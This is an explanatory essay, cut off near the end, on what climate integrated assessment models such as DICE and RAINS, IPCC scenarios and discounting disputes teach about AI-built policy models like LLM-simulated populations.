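# What climate integrated assessment models teach about AI models that guide collective decisions

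## Climate assessment models and AI-built policy models

An integrated assessment model (IAM) is a computer model that links the economy, energy and land use to greenhouse gas emissions and the climate. Governments and researchers use IAMs to compare climate policies, for example a carbon tax against no tax, or fast cuts in emissions against slow ones. Much of the evidence behind climate targets and official carbon prices comes from these models.

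More recently, researchers have started to build policy models with artificial intelligence (AI). An AI-built policy model is a model of society, the economy or the environment that AI learns, writes or runs, and that people use to compare public choices. In one common design, a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, simulates thousands of citizens. AI-built policy models have hardly any record yet, so it is worth studying IAMs, which have a record of more than thirty years and well-documented disputes about what they got wrong.

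### Comparing choices before anyone can see the results

A government that introduces a carbon tax can never observe how the same decades would have gone without it, and most of the tax's effect on temperature comes long after the vote. Medical researchers handle a similar problem by giving some patients a drug and others a placebo, but climate researchers have no second planet to use as a control. They use a model as a substitute, running it once without the tax and once with it while keeping everything else unchanged, and treat the difference between the two runs as the effect of the policy.

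Both runs share most of their assumptions, so comparing them does not reveal a mistake in a shared assumption. Bert Metz, a former co-chair of the UN climate panel's working group on cutting emissions, made a similar point in Carbon Brief's explainer on IAMs, *Q&A* (2018), when he said that the picture is as strong as the assumptions under it. In the same piece, Detlef van Vuuren, a Dutch modeller, said that the results are answers to "what if?" questions, not forecasts or blueprints.

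People can also react to a model's projections. If a run without new policy shows severe warming and governments cut emissions because of it, the projected future never arrives, and nobody can check whether the model was right about it. Economists also often treat climate policy as a search for the best path. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, a 2026 paper on choice under uncertainty, objects that this presumes a planner who knows enough to carry out the search.

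### One run from input to output

The IAM Consortium, the modellers' association, describes IAMs as simplified representations of complex physical and social systems. Following a single run is the easiest way to see how much they simplify.

The modeller starts by entering population and income figures for each region of the world, usually up to 2100. The modeller also enters technology costs, such as today's price of a coal plant or a wind farm and how fast that price will change, and an estimate of how much oil is left in the ground and what it would cost to extract. In some models wind and solar power get cheaper as they spread, while in others the modeller fixes their future cost in advance.

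An energy module, one of several linked programs inside the IAM, turns these inputs into demand for things like heating and travel. More people and higher incomes generally mean more demand, unless the modeller assumes large gains in efficiency. Fuels and power stations then compete to meet that demand, mainly on cost. A land module similarly estimates demand for food. Larger and richer populations eat more and shift towards Western diets, so farms need more land, some of it cleared from forest.

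The modules pass results back and forth. If rising energy demand pushes up the price of fuel, the economy module may then project slower growth in demand. This is what "integrated" means, and it lets a modeller trace side effects that a model of the power sector alone would leave out, such as higher food prices caused by a biofuel policy.

The assessment model then calculates emissions from burning fuel, clearing forest, keeping livestock and spreading fertiliser. A small climate model converts these emissions into warming. *Annex III*, the methods appendix to a 2022 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), explains why modellers use a small one. The IPCC, the UN body that assesses climate research for governments, considers thousands of scenarios, and full-scale climate models need far too much computing time for that. Modellers therefore tune the small models to match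 the larger body of climate science as closely as they can.

After estimating warming, some IAMs convert it into economic damage, while others compare it with a target, such as the 2°C limit.

### Two families of IAM

A cost-benefit IAM weighs the cost of cutting emissions against the damage avoided, and computes a best path or a price per tonne of carbon dioxide. The best-known is DICE, which the American economist William Nordhaus introduced in 1992. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) describes the 2016 version. For each five-year step, the software sets how much the whole world consumes and what share of emissions it cuts. Output produces emissions, emissions produce warming, and warming reduces output through a damage function (the equation that turns a rise in temperature into a loss of income or welfare). Cutting emissions also reduces output. The software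 searches for the path that gives the highest total welfare over time.

The same calculation gives the social cost of carbon, the estimated monetary value of the harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Models of this kind are small, and many can run in a spreadsheet.

Process-based IAMs are much larger. They represent individual technologies, fuels, crops and regions, and they usually find the cheapest way to meet a climate target set by someone else. Modellers often enter the target as a carbon budget, a cap on total future emissions. Suppose cutting the next tonne from German lorries would cost $200 and cutting the next tonne from Indian steelworks would cost $50. The software shifts effort from the lorries to the steelworks until the last tonne cut costs the same everywhere. This minimises the total cost to the world but doesn't determine who should pay, which modellers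 may or may not address by adding payments between countries.

Many process-based models also assume perfect foresight. If a coal plant would be the cheapest source of electricity this year but a later carbon tax would close it early, the model builds something else now. Other models solve one period at a time, without using information about later periods, and are better suited to questions about delay and bad early investments.

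Nearly all process-based IAMs leave out the effect of warming on the economy. Even in a run with a lot of warming, incomes keep growing as though the heat did no harm. The "cost" of a climate target in such a model therefore includes the expense of cutting emissions but does not account for the damage those cuts prevent. Cost-benefit IAMs include that damage, but only by reducing floods, crop failures and deaths to a few equations.

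The two families overlap somewhat. *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the economic core of cost-benefit models is also part of many process-based ones. Modellers also sometimes run a process-based IAM without a target, to see what emissions would follow from countries' existing pledges.

### Scenarios and baselines

A scenario is an internally consistent, numerical account of one possible future. It depends on stated assumptions and is not a forecast. An IPCC (2023) workshop report on the use of scenarios also describes them as plausible and internally consistent. To keep a scenario consistent, a modeller who assumes fast income growth and flat energy demand has to include something that reconciles the two, such as better insulation or a shift to services.

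Modellers compare policies against a baseline, which is a scenario without added climate policy. The IPCC acknowledges that there is no standard definition of which policies a baseline should include. One team leaves out climate policy altogether, while another includes national pledges and extends them beyond 2030. If the second team then calculates the cost of limiting warming to 2°C, its estimate excludes the cost of keeping those pledges, so the target looks cheaper.

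*Scenarios* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, points out that many futures are possible without new climate policy, and that scenario experts refuse to rank any as more likely than the rest. Yet people often call a baseline "business as usual", which suggests there is only one. An IPCC report from 2000 already noted that researchers kept picking a single high-emission scenario as their baseline, despite explicit advice to use the full set.

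Researchers in this field constantly use two sets of scenarios. The Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs) are emission pathways that lead to specified levels of extra heating, for use in climate models. The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) are five storylines about how the world might develop without climate change or climate policy, and they include figures for population and economic growth. Modellers can pair a storyline with a level of heating and work out what it would take to reach that level in that world.

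### Three kinds of AI-built policy model

The most familiar kind is the population simulation, in which language models play the parts of many people. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes one built for emergency planning at a university. About 13,000 simulated students, relatives and emergency staff attend a graduation ceremony in a copy of the real stadium. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 decides what each person does and writes their messages to each other. A separate program with fixed rules moves them and stops them from colliding. When the designers announced a bomb threat in one part of the stadium, some of the simulated people headed for the exits and others looked for their families.

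This sounds like what a crowd would do, but that is weaker evidence than matching a real crowd. Opinion surveys allow a stricter test, because researchers can put the same questions to real people. Smith (2026) made this comparison for the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*. The simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. A minister relying on them would think the public more divided than it is. Governments are still trying out such tools. *Before It Goes Public*, a September 2026 article by Singapore's technology agency, GovTech, describes AI personas that help officials spot problems in public messages before release.

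Other projects attach AI to an existing scientific model. Climate modelling has an obvious use for this, because the SSP storylines describe many things only as "low", "medium" or "high", and each modelling team has to turn those words into figures for its own model. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) gives this kind of work to a language model, which plays a panel of three experts, including a specialist in integrated assessment. The panel lists the variables that a chosen storyline needs, agrees on a value for each and adds a range of uncertainty. The results become inputs to an assessment model, whose equations stay as readable as before. But a single system plays all three experts, so their "consensus" is weak evidence that three real experts would have agreed.

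AI can also take over the policy side of an IAM. *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies* connects an IAM to reinforcement learning, in which software agents learn by trial and error, to explore how fair different climate policies are.

Shared world models, which would be built with AI and used by many parties as a common basis for decisions, are mostly still proposals. One version is the Open Agency Architecture, proposed by the British-based researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple. As *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an Open Agency* summarises it, developers would have AI learn a model of the world, ask people separately which futures they want, and then plan using both. The *Gaia Network* proposal is looser. The network would resemble the web, with linked models of cause and effect in place of pages, and rival models of the same farm or city would compete on how well they predict.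 Its designers tried parts of the idea in a pilot on farming and land restoration. They say they did not fully build or validate its economic system or its method for deciding whom to trust, and a network of competing parties would depend heavily on both.

Public money has gone into related work. In its *Safeguarded AI TA1.4 call for proposals* (2024), the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) asked for ways to let diverse groups deliberate about acceptable risk. The programme has since narrowed its focus to mathematical tools and cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

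"World model" has another meaning that is now far more common. It usually refers to a system that learns how a physical scene changes when somebody acts in it, so that a robot can practise in a simulated warehouse or a user can walk through a generated video. The term began in physics simulation and robotics, and Chang (2026), in *What are AI ‘world models’*, reports little agreement on what such a model should be. These systems need not involve public policy.

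The two meanings could still overlap. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* that a city could use a world model to see how a power failure might spread and to compare responses before a crisis. A world model used this way would also be an AI-built policy model, whatever its makers first intended.

### Where a value judgement can sit

A value judgement is a choice about what matters, or whose interests count and how much, that evidence alone cannot settle. Suppose a town can afford one new bus route. One option would save 200 commuters five minutes each, and the other would take 20 elderly people to a hospital they cannot otherwise reach. Passenger counts and timetables help the council compare the routes, but someone still has to decide how much a hospital visit matters relative to a shorter commute.

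A model can express that decision in a single number. DICE multiplies future welfare by 0.985 for every year of delay, as Cai reports, while the British economist Nicholas Stern argued on ethical grounds for 0.999. Because the factor compounds, welfare a century from now counts for about 22 per cent of its present weight under the first value and about 90 per cent under the second. Stern's choice gives a much higher social cost of carbon, and temperature measurements could not show which value is right.

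A value judgment can also be built into an equation. For each period, DICE calculates welfare from the world's average consumption per person and the number of people. Two worlds with the same population and the same average get the same score, even if one has mass poverty and the other has none. The formula therefore ignores inequality within a generation, even though nobody entered that as an explicit rule. Changing the discount factor would not fix this.

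The choice of question is harder to spot, because it comes before the model runs. Carbon Brief describes a gradual shift in climate modelling from projecting what would happen under given conditions to working out how the world could reach a given target. A modeller who looks for the cheapest route to 2°C has accepted 2°C as the goal and lowest total cost as the test of a good route. Someone who cared most about getting electricity to poor households could use the same software to answer a different question, and the results might call for different power stations in different countries.

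Anyone who disagrees with the 0.985 in DICE can find it, change it and run the model again. Much of what simulated people do in a population simulation can't be changed this way, because their behaviour comes from a language model's training. That is one reason to doubt that the climate community's safeguards will transfer. IAM teams have published assumptions and code, run several models on the same question, compared old results with later events and faced critics from outside the field. Which of these safeguards worked for climate models, and would they work for AI-built ones?

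## How climate models became the shared reference for policy

Safeguards matter only for a model that people rely on, and governments took about forty years to start relying on global computer models. The equations improved in that time, but much of the change came from who ran the models, who supplied the data and who else needed the results.

### World3 and the energy models

In 1972 a team led by Dennis Meadows at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *The Limits to Growth*. The team worked with the Club of Rome, a group of industrialists, officials and scientists worried about the effects of economic growth. The team's computer model, World3, tracked population, capital, pollution, food production and non-renewable resources, and treated the world as a single region. In the model, unchecked growth led to the collapse of civilisation within a century.

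The book became a bestseller, and economists attacked it. They objected mainly that the people in World3 could not adapt, as Cassen and Cointe recount in *From The Limits to Growth to Greenhouse Gas Emissions Pathways* (2022). The model had no prices, so a metal that ran short never became expensive and nobody had a reason to look for a substitute. Researchers at the University of Sussex showed that the equations for capital made collapse a typical result. In 1973, William Nordhaus, who introduced DICE twenty years later, made a similar criticism of an earlier version of the model. Both Nordhaus and the Sussex researchers found that small changes to the rate of technical progress could prevent the collapse.

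Meadows's team had deliberately left out technologies that did not yet work, because they did not want to stake the future on inventions whose side effects nobody could assess. Better data would not have settled the disagreement over this choice, which was partly about how much risk to accept. *Modelling global futures*, a paper that compares World3 with IAMs, calls World3's bad reputation undeserved but agrees that it struggled to influence policy.

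Over the next few years, international bodies paid for rival models. An Argentine team working for the International Labour Organization studied how poor countries could meet basic needs, and recommended self-sufficiency. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, preferred free trade and continued growth. Each study had its own model and its own preferred future, and none became a shared reference.

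The 1973 oil crisis led modellers to the narrower question of how the world could supply itself with energy. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute near Vienna with members from both sides of the Cold War, worked on this question until 1981. IIASA had to stay neutral, so it presented the work as a factual basis governments could use to settle their own political questions.

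IIASA's energy scenarios were less neutral than they seemed. Bill Keepin, who had access to the models while working at IIASA, found that they did little more than reproduce the assumptions fed into them. The scenarios contained a large share of fast-breeder reactors, nuclear plants that make more fuel than they use, mainly because the modellers had assumed without explanation that their cost would drop sharply around 2000. The Sussex group had made a similar criticism of World3. But IIASA survived the criticism, and so did one of its models, MESSAGE, which later supplied scenarios to the IPCC. An IIASA researcher, Nebojša Nakićenović, had helped write a study of how fuels replaced each other between 1860 and 1975, which even the critics praised. He later became a central figure in the IPCC's scenario work.

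### Why negotiators accepted a model of acid rain

IIASA began work in 1983 on RAINS, a model of air pollution in Europe. Power stations and vehicles in one country were damaging forests and lakes in another, so the governments had to negotiate. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* points out that they agreed their first joint step in 1985 without an integrated model, a 30 per cent cut in emissions for every country.

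The negotiators had in mind a uniform cut of 60 per cent for the next agreement. *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems* (Hordijk and Amann, 2007) explains why this was wasteful. Soils formed from limestone neutralise acid, unlike those formed from granite, so a tonne of sulphur dioxide does more harm in some places than in others. Cutting it also costs more in some countries. RAINS combined each country's emissions and control costs with the path of the pollution through the air. It then compared the acid that landed on each ecosystem with a "critical load", the amount the ecosystem could take every year without long-term damage.

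In 1992 the negotiators asked IIASA to analyse a range of scenarios. In one, the share of ecosystems receiving too much sulphur fell from 30 per cent in 1990 to 7 per cent. With small changes, this scenario became the basis of the protocol that 33 governments agreed in 1994. Hordijk and Amann estimated the saving, compared with equal cuts, at several billion euros a year.

Unequal cuts are hard to justify at home, so the governments needed strong reasons to trust the figures. The researchers came from many countries, and scientific organisations in East and West paid for the institute. Each country reviewed its own input data with the modellers. An official could learn the software in a few hours and use it to estimate what a proposal would cost. Negotiators also compared three different models, according to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides based on a 1999 article by Hordijk, Amann and a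 colleague.

Hordijk and Amann both led work on RAINS, so this is the modellers' own explanation of their success. They acknowledge that choosing between protecting forests and reducing people's exposure to ozone is a political decision that no formal model can make. Clair Gough of the University of Manchester was warier at a 2025 conference on climate action. According to *Beyond integrated assessments to understand climate impacts* (Chapman, Lamb and colleagues, 2025), she argued that a model like RAINS can have decisive political influence while containing value judgements, and that negotiators should treat it as one input among many.

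### Four generations of IPCC scenarios

Climate scientists first needed scenarios because climate models calculate warming from emissions, which they need as input. The IPCC began supplying these scenarios soon after its creation in 1988, and *Scenarios* lists four generations of them.

| Generation | Developed | Contents | Models used |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA90 | 1988–1990 | 4 scenarios | ASF (US) and IMAGE (Netherlands) |
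| IS92 | 1991–1994 | 6 scenarios | ASF |
| SRES | 1996–2000 | 40 scenarios, including 6 "markers" | 6 models from Europe, Japan and the US |
| RCPs and SSPs | 2005–2016 | 4 emission pathways and 5 storylines | One model for each pathway, many for the storylines |

The IS92 set was the first to give global estimates for the full range of greenhouse gases. For the *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (SRES), the IPCC used a writing team of fifty and invited other researchers to take part. The team wrote four storylines about how the world might develop, had six modelling groups turn them into numbers, and picked six marker scenarios to stand for the rest. Climate modellers could run their models only once the emissions scenarios were ready, and researchers who study floods or harvests then had to wait for the climate results.

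The IPCC wanted a faster way to make scenarios for its fifth report, published in 2013 and 2014. It also had to decide whether to keep making them at all, since its main job is to assess other people's research. At a meeting in 2006, it handed the work to "the research community" and described itself as a catalyst. It did this to protect its independence and avoid a technocratic process.

Cointe, Cassen and Nadaï interviewed 15 modellers and experts for *Organising Policy-Relevant Knowledge for Climate Action* (2019), and found that IAM teams had informally persuaded the IPCC's leadership that they could run the scenario process. One founder of the modellers' consortium recalled that the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, worried that the teams had no funding or support, so a few of them "got together overnight and said: we are starting a new institution". They formally created the IAM Consortium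 (IAMC) in 2007. Its founders were Nakićenović, Mikiko Kainuma of Japan and John Weyant of Stanford University. Two of the three had worked on SRES, and many of the same people continued to make scenarios after the IPCC stopped making them itself.

The new method let research groups work in parallel instead of one after another. Modellers picked four published emission pathways, the RCPs, and gave them to climate scientists straight away, while others wrote the SSP storylines.

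### How authority built up

Much of the IAMC's influence came from helping many models produce comparable results. It does not produce scenarios itself and has no permanent funding. Teams entered their figures in a common template, with the same variables and regions for every ten years up to 2100, and IIASA stored them on its servers. One modeller told Cointe and colleagues that a team used to send three or four scenarios in a spreadsheet, which somebody turned into slides by hand. The modeller said each team might now submit twenty to a database, where anyone with the right script could analyse them. Later projects used the same format and usually the same servers.

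Other sciences came to depend on the results. In *Scenarios*, Béatrice Cointe calls the IPCC's scenarios "boundary objects", meaning things that several groups share but use differently. To a climate physicist, an RCP is a list of emissions. A biologist can use the climate calculated from it to study a forest, and an economist can ask what it would cost to stay on that path. None of them needs to understand the others' models. But once a decade of forest studies has used the same four pathways, a researcher who picks a different one can no longer compare results with colleagues. Cointe also notes that people often pass on the scenarios without their assumptions and limits, even when the original authors stated them clearly.

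It was hard for a rival team to get its scenarios into the reports. The team needed a model that covered most of the energy system and could supply the required variables, and it helped to belong to the large comparison projects. The fifth report's database held 1,184 scenarios from 30 models, and eleven models supplied 966 of them. Nine comparison projects produced about 95 per cent of the scenarios, and the two largest produced 740. The leader of one team called taking part "a matter of pedigree". The projects also brought in money, above all from the European Commission, which wanted to know how to meet its 2°C goal.

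The closeness helped teams learn how each other's models behaved, document them better and argue less about basics. But one modeller described "group thinking", and others complained that answering shared questions left too little time for improving their own model. Newcomers to the database couldn't read the figures properly without knowing how each project had set up its runs, which modellers mostly passed on in conversation.

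Many IAMC members were also lead authors on the fifth report's volume on cutting emissions, particularly the chapter based on IAM results. In another chapter of the book edited by De Pryck and Hulme, Petersen, a former Dutch government delegate to the IPCC, describes how lead authors point out a gap in the research, fill it themselves, and then have more influence on the next report. Publications on IAMs rise sharply before each round. Petersen sees a potential conflict of interest, though it can arise without bad faith, because the people who know a gap best are often the ones able to fill it.

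*Anticipating futures through models* (van Beek, Hajer and colleagues, 2020) is the fullest attempt to explain how the models gained this role. It draws on the literature, interviews and a quantitative analysis of documents to divide the years from 1970 to 2015 into five phases. In each phase the models played a different role between science and policy, and the modellers adjusted their scenarios to what policymakers wanted to know. Utrecht University's summary of the research, *Why are models so widely used in climate policy?*, describes how the models were used first to put problems on the agenda, then to help formulate targets, and finally to monitor political ambition.

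Van Beek and colleagues separate background conditions, such as more computing power and a general trust in numbers, from causes specific to IAMs. The models were flexible and broad enough to cover new subjects, from the causes of warming to its effects and the responses to it. The modellers also kept looking for ways to be useful. Van Beek and colleagues call this "institutional work", the steady effort people put into building and keeping a position. This explanation fits the overnight founding of the IAMC well. But one of the paper's co-authors, Detlef van Vuuren, is a leading modeller, and an outsider might have given more weight to the IPCC's choice of whom to rely on.

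### Counting the citations

Gusheva, Pfenninger and Lilliestam (2024), in *Past peak prominence*, tried to measure how dominant the models had become. They searched for the names of 185 IAM researchers in all 33,585 references in the IPCC's six reports on cutting emissions. On average, 10.2 per cent of the references were to their work. IAM research makes up about 1 to 5 per cent of the academic literature on cutting emissions, so the reports contained between three and eight times its share of that literature.

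The summaries for policymakers, which most officials read instead of the full reports, needed a different method because their statements cite chapters rather than papers. Gusheva and colleagues identified the chapters where IAM research supplied more than a fifth of the references. Across the third to sixth reports, those chapters made up 14.4 per cent of the full reports but received 28.8 per cent of the citations in the summaries. This is indirect evidence of IAM research's influence, because a statement that cites one of these chapters may rest on other material in it.

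*Climate-economic models overrepresented in policy assessments*, a 2025 notice about the same study from Friedrich-Alexander University, where Lilliestam works, gives larger figures. It says IAMs appear at least 10 times more often in the reports than their share of the climate policy literature would suggest, and 20 times more often in the summaries. The tenfold figure seems to fit a comparison with all climate research, of which IAM work makes up 0.5 to 1 per cent. For comparisons with research on cutting emissions, the published range of three to eight times is safer to quote.

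The count may be too high, because a researcher who had co-written a single IAM paper could get onto the list, and all of that person's cited work then counted as IAM research. It may also be too low, because the list leaves out some modellers. The overlap between modellers and assessors is easier to establish. For each report, a small group wrote more than half of the IAM research cited. Everyone in the third report's group also helped write that report, as did 83 per cent of the sixth report's group.

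IAM research's share of IPCC references has since fallen. It supplied more than a tenth of the references in over 60 per cent of chapters in the fifth report, compared with 20 per cent of chapters in the sixth. Gusheva and colleagues think this is most likely because other research on cutting emissions grew faster, and that the IPCC may have done little to cause the change.

A high share of citations may be justified. In a separate highlight, FAU (2025) says the models "most likely" have an unduly high impact, but Gusheva and colleagues concede that some research is more relevant to policy than other research. Modellers argue that few other tools could supply what the IPCC needed. Someone who wants to know how fast the world must stop burning coal to stay below 2°C cannot get the answer by combining a Swedish study of carbon taxes with an Indian study of solar subsidies, because the studies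 use different years and definitions and leave out most countries. An IAM gives figures for every region and sector that are at least consistent with one another.

Some of the critics accept much of this. Gusheva and colleagues cite earlier work which found that no other field had pulled its results together for policymakers in a comparable way. They also worry that the chapters of a report might become disconnected if IAMs declined and nothing else linked them. William Lamb works at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, which runs one of the main IAMs. At the conference that Chapman and colleagues describe, he called the models' evidence indispensable, but added that concentrating the work in a few institutions slows change and shuts out dissenting ways of framing the problem.

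The defence is right about what was available, but the IPCC's timetable and European Commission funding had helped determine which field was ready. Politics may also partly explain the models' prominence in the summaries, whose text governments must approve. Gusheva and colleagues suggest that global results are easier to accept because they do not single out any country.

### Public backing and convenience

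Some of these steps needed a public institution. Only the IPCC could ask for one set of scenarios on behalf of all its working groups. The IAMC was new and had no money of its own, and it owed much of its early standing to the IPCC's decision to let it coordinate the work. World3 had a bestselling book, but no institution had members who needed more results from the model. In the acid-rain talks, the treaty process also let governments check the data about their own countries before they accepted results based on it.

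Other steps happened simply because they were convenient. A flood researcher would download a file without being told to, because it was free, well organised and already used by colleagues. Official advice could not easily change such habits, as the continued use of a single high-emission baseline showed. Modellers still complain that outsiders treat the scenario database as a statistical sample.

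An AI-built policy model could spread through convenience alone. If a company offered ministries a cheap simulated public with results in a standard format, officials could come to depend on it without any treaty or UN panel. The model might then gain the kind of influence IAMs have. Governments met with the RAINS team to go through their own figures, but the people simulated by the AI model would have no similar way to review how it represents them.

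## How discounting, damages and welfare weights set the cost-benefit answer

The carbon price that a cost-benefit IAM produces depends mostly on a few numbers and curves that modellers have to choose. This is easiest to see in DICE, which is small enough to read in full. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) sets out the 2023 version in fifteen numbered equations.

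### The price of one more tonne

The total welfare that DICE maximises is:

W = sum over all periods of U(c) × L × Π

Here c is average consumption per person in a five-year period and L is the number of people. U converts consumption into welfare, and each extra dollar adds less than the one before. Π is a discount factor that gives less weight to welfare in later periods.

With the figure that Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) printed in a draft of the same paper, the damage function is:

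share of output lost = 0.003467 × T²

T is warming since 1765, in degrees Celsius. The formula gives a loss of 3.1 per cent at 3 °C and 7.0 per cent at 4.5 °C.

To find the social cost of carbon, a modeller adds one tonne to a given year's emissions and converts the resulting fall in W into money. Suppose the extra tonne makes the world half a trillionth of a degree warmer. In a year when world output is $200 trillion and warming stands at 2 °C, the extra loss under the formula is about $1.40. At 3 °C the damage curve is steeper, so the loss is about $2.10. The modeller calculates this loss for every later year, discounts each one to the present and adds them up.

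Because the curve steepens, the price also depends on how much everyone else emits. For a tonne emitted in 2020, Barrage and Nordhaus get $66 if current policies continue, but $50 if the world follows the path that DICE ranks best, because that world is cooler.

### The Ramsey rule and the Stern–Nordhaus dispute

Much of the harm from a tonne comes decades later, so the price depends heavily on how a modeller compares a dollar then with a dollar now. The usual tool is a rule named after Frank Ramsey, who worked on the problem in the 1920s:

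r = ρ + ηg

The discount rate on money is r, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. Pure time preference, ρ (rho), is the yearly discount on future welfare, which gives the factor of 0.985 in the 2016 version of DICE. The term η (eta) measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income, and if η is 2 it is worth a quarter as much. If consumption per person grows 2 per cent a year, people a century from now will be about seven times richer. An extra dollar for them then counts for about a seventh of a dollar today if η is 1, and about a fiftieth if η is 2, before ρ reduces it further.

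In a 2006 review for the British government, Stern set ρ at 0.1 per cent and η at 1. With growth of 1.3 per cent, that gives a discount rate of 1.4 per cent. Nordhaus's values at the time were 1.5 per cent for ρ and 2 for η. With growth of 2 per cent, they give a rate of 5.5 per cent. A $1 million loss 100 years from now is worth about $249,000 today at Stern's rate and about $4,700 at Nordhaus's. Pindyck reported in *Climate Change Policy* (2013) that Stern's conclusions were consistent with a carbon price above $200 a tonne, and Nordhaus's with a price of about $20 or less.

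Only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two rates come from ρ, although people often remember the dispute as being about it. The rest comes from η and growth. In *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages* (2010), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman set ρ at zero on ethical grounds and still got a rate of 6 per cent, because he chose 3 for η. He therefore gave future generations' welfare full weight but discounted their money more steeply than Nordhaus did.

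Modellers criticised more than the Stern Review's discount rate. In *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2007) argued that Stern's case for immediate drastic cuts depended decisively on combining a near-zero ρ with a particular welfare formula. Tol and Yohe (2006) accepted that the low rate was open to debate, but argued that Stern's team had counted risk twice and had assumed that people would stay equally vulnerable for two centuries or more. In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, Weitzman (2007) also doubted Stern's low rate, but thought economists knew much less about the right rate than they supposed.

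Growth is an empirical matter, even if nobody can forecast it well a century ahead. Whether ρ should be zero is an ethical question. The choice of η is partly empirical and partly ethical. Pindyck reports that estimates based on how people behave towards risk range from about 1.5 to at least 4. Someone who treats η as a dislike of inequality between generations might choose 1 to 3.

Nordhaus chose ρ and η together so that r would match market returns. A good argument for this is that a government that spends $50,000 today to prevent a $1 million loss in a century could have left its descendants richer by investing the money, since $4,700 invested at 5.5 per cent grows to $1 million in that time. But this requires somebody to make the investment, keep it going for a hundred years and pass the proceeds to the people who suffer the damage. Market returns also reflect what living people want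 for themselves, and Stanton (2010) points out in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* that using such preferences to weigh one generation against another is quite a different step.

Barrage and Nordhaus write in their draft that their approach is not a defence of existing conditions as desirable, just as a marine biologist normally passes no moral judgement on what whales eat. The comparison suits the part of DICE that projects what will happen under current policy. It suits the part that calculates the best policy less well, because that calculation requires a judgement about what is desirable.

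The table uses constant discount rates. Its last column comes from Barrage and Nordhaus, in 2019 dollars.

| Discount rate | Value today of $1 million lost in 100 years | Social cost of a tonne emitted in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $370,000 | $485 |
| 2% | $138,000 | $176 |
| 3% | $52,000 | $87 |
| 4% | $20,000 | $49 |
| 5% | $7,600 | $32 |

The carbon price falls less steeply than the value of the distant loss, because some of the damage from a tonne arrives sooner.

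Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting Disentangled*, surveyed experts and found that more than three-quarters would accept a discount rate of 2 per cent. The working-paper version reports over 200 experts and a mean recommendation of 2.27 per cent, with answers from 0 to 10 per cent. Most didn't follow the simple Ramsey rule in recommending a rate. A finance ministry can use 2 per cent as a compromise that experts accept for different reasons, but their agreement doesn't show that the rate is right, because expertise in discounting gives nobody special authority on what the living owe to people in 2126. A US government working group that needed a single central rate chose 3 per cent without saying whether it was correct.

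### Two damage curves that agree until it matters

All these prices depend on an assumed damage function. Barrage and Nordhaus estimated a 3.1 per cent loss at 3 °C. They took 1.6 percentage points of this from a survey of published studies and 1 percentage point from a study of tipping points, such as the collapse of an ice sheet. They added the remaining 0.5, about a sixth of the total, as a "judgmental adjustment", because the published studies generally leave out things like extreme weather, lost species and social unrest.

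The shape of the damage curve matters more than its height at 3 °C. In 2010 Weitzman took the damage formula from the 2008 version of DICE, which also rises with the square of warming, and added a term that rises with warming to the power of 6.754. When warming doubles, the squared term grows fourfold and the added term about 108-fold. The added term is tiny at 2 °C but far exceeds the squared term at 6 °C.

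| Warming | Share lost, DICE 2008 | Share lost, Weitzman | Share lost, DICE 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 1% | 1% | 1.4% |
| 3 °C | 2% | 3% | 3.1% |
| 4 °C | 4% | 9% | 5.5% |
| 6 °C | 8% | 50% | 12.5% |

Economists can't use past data to choose between these curves, because the curves separate only at temperatures that no human economy has experienced. There are good records of how harvests and deaths respond to hot years, but the temperature swings in those records are small and brief. Pindyck notes that nobody has observed an economy over the 20 or 50 years after a 5 °C rise. Comparing warm countries with cold ones doesn't help much either. As Weitzman says, the fact that people live well in places 12 °C warmer than Yakutsk in Siberia can't justify an estimate of what would happen if the whole planet warmed by 12 °C. The world was last about 8 °C warmer than now some 55 million years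 ago, when alligators lived near the North Pole.

Weitzman had no better evidence for his own curve. He picked a 50 per cent loss at 6 °C and a 99 per cent loss at 12 °C because they seemed plausible to him, and fitted the formula to them. Above about 4 °C, he wrote, "anybody's guess here is as good as mine". Barrage and Nordhaus also warn against using their function above 4 °C.

The guess still has large consequences. Weitzman calculated how much consumption it would be worth giving up permanently to hold greenhouse gases at 550 parts per million instead of 750. He assumed that damage would begin only after 150 years and discounted at 6 per cent. The answer was practically nothing with the 2008 DICE damage curve and about 41 per cent with his own. The high discount rate didn't cancel the damage because his welfare formula gives enormous weight to a small chance that people lose nearly everything.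 Weitzman called this a toy model and its conclusions suggestive at most. Still, it shows that a debate about the discount rate alone may overlook a more important input, the damage curve.

All the curves in the table also share the assumption that warming reduces each year's output but doesn't affect productivity growth. Pindyck argues that warming should slow growth itself, partly because money spent on sea walls and air conditioning can't go into research or new factories. He cites a study of 136 countries over 50 years, by Dell, Jones and Olken, which found that higher temperatures reduced growth rates. Slower growth compounds, so if warming cut annual growth from 2 per cent to 1.9, output after a century would be about 9 per cent lower, and the gap would keep widening.

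### How Negishi weights cancel redistribution

RICE, the sister model of DICE, divides the world into several regions, which forces modellers to decide how much a dollar counts in each.

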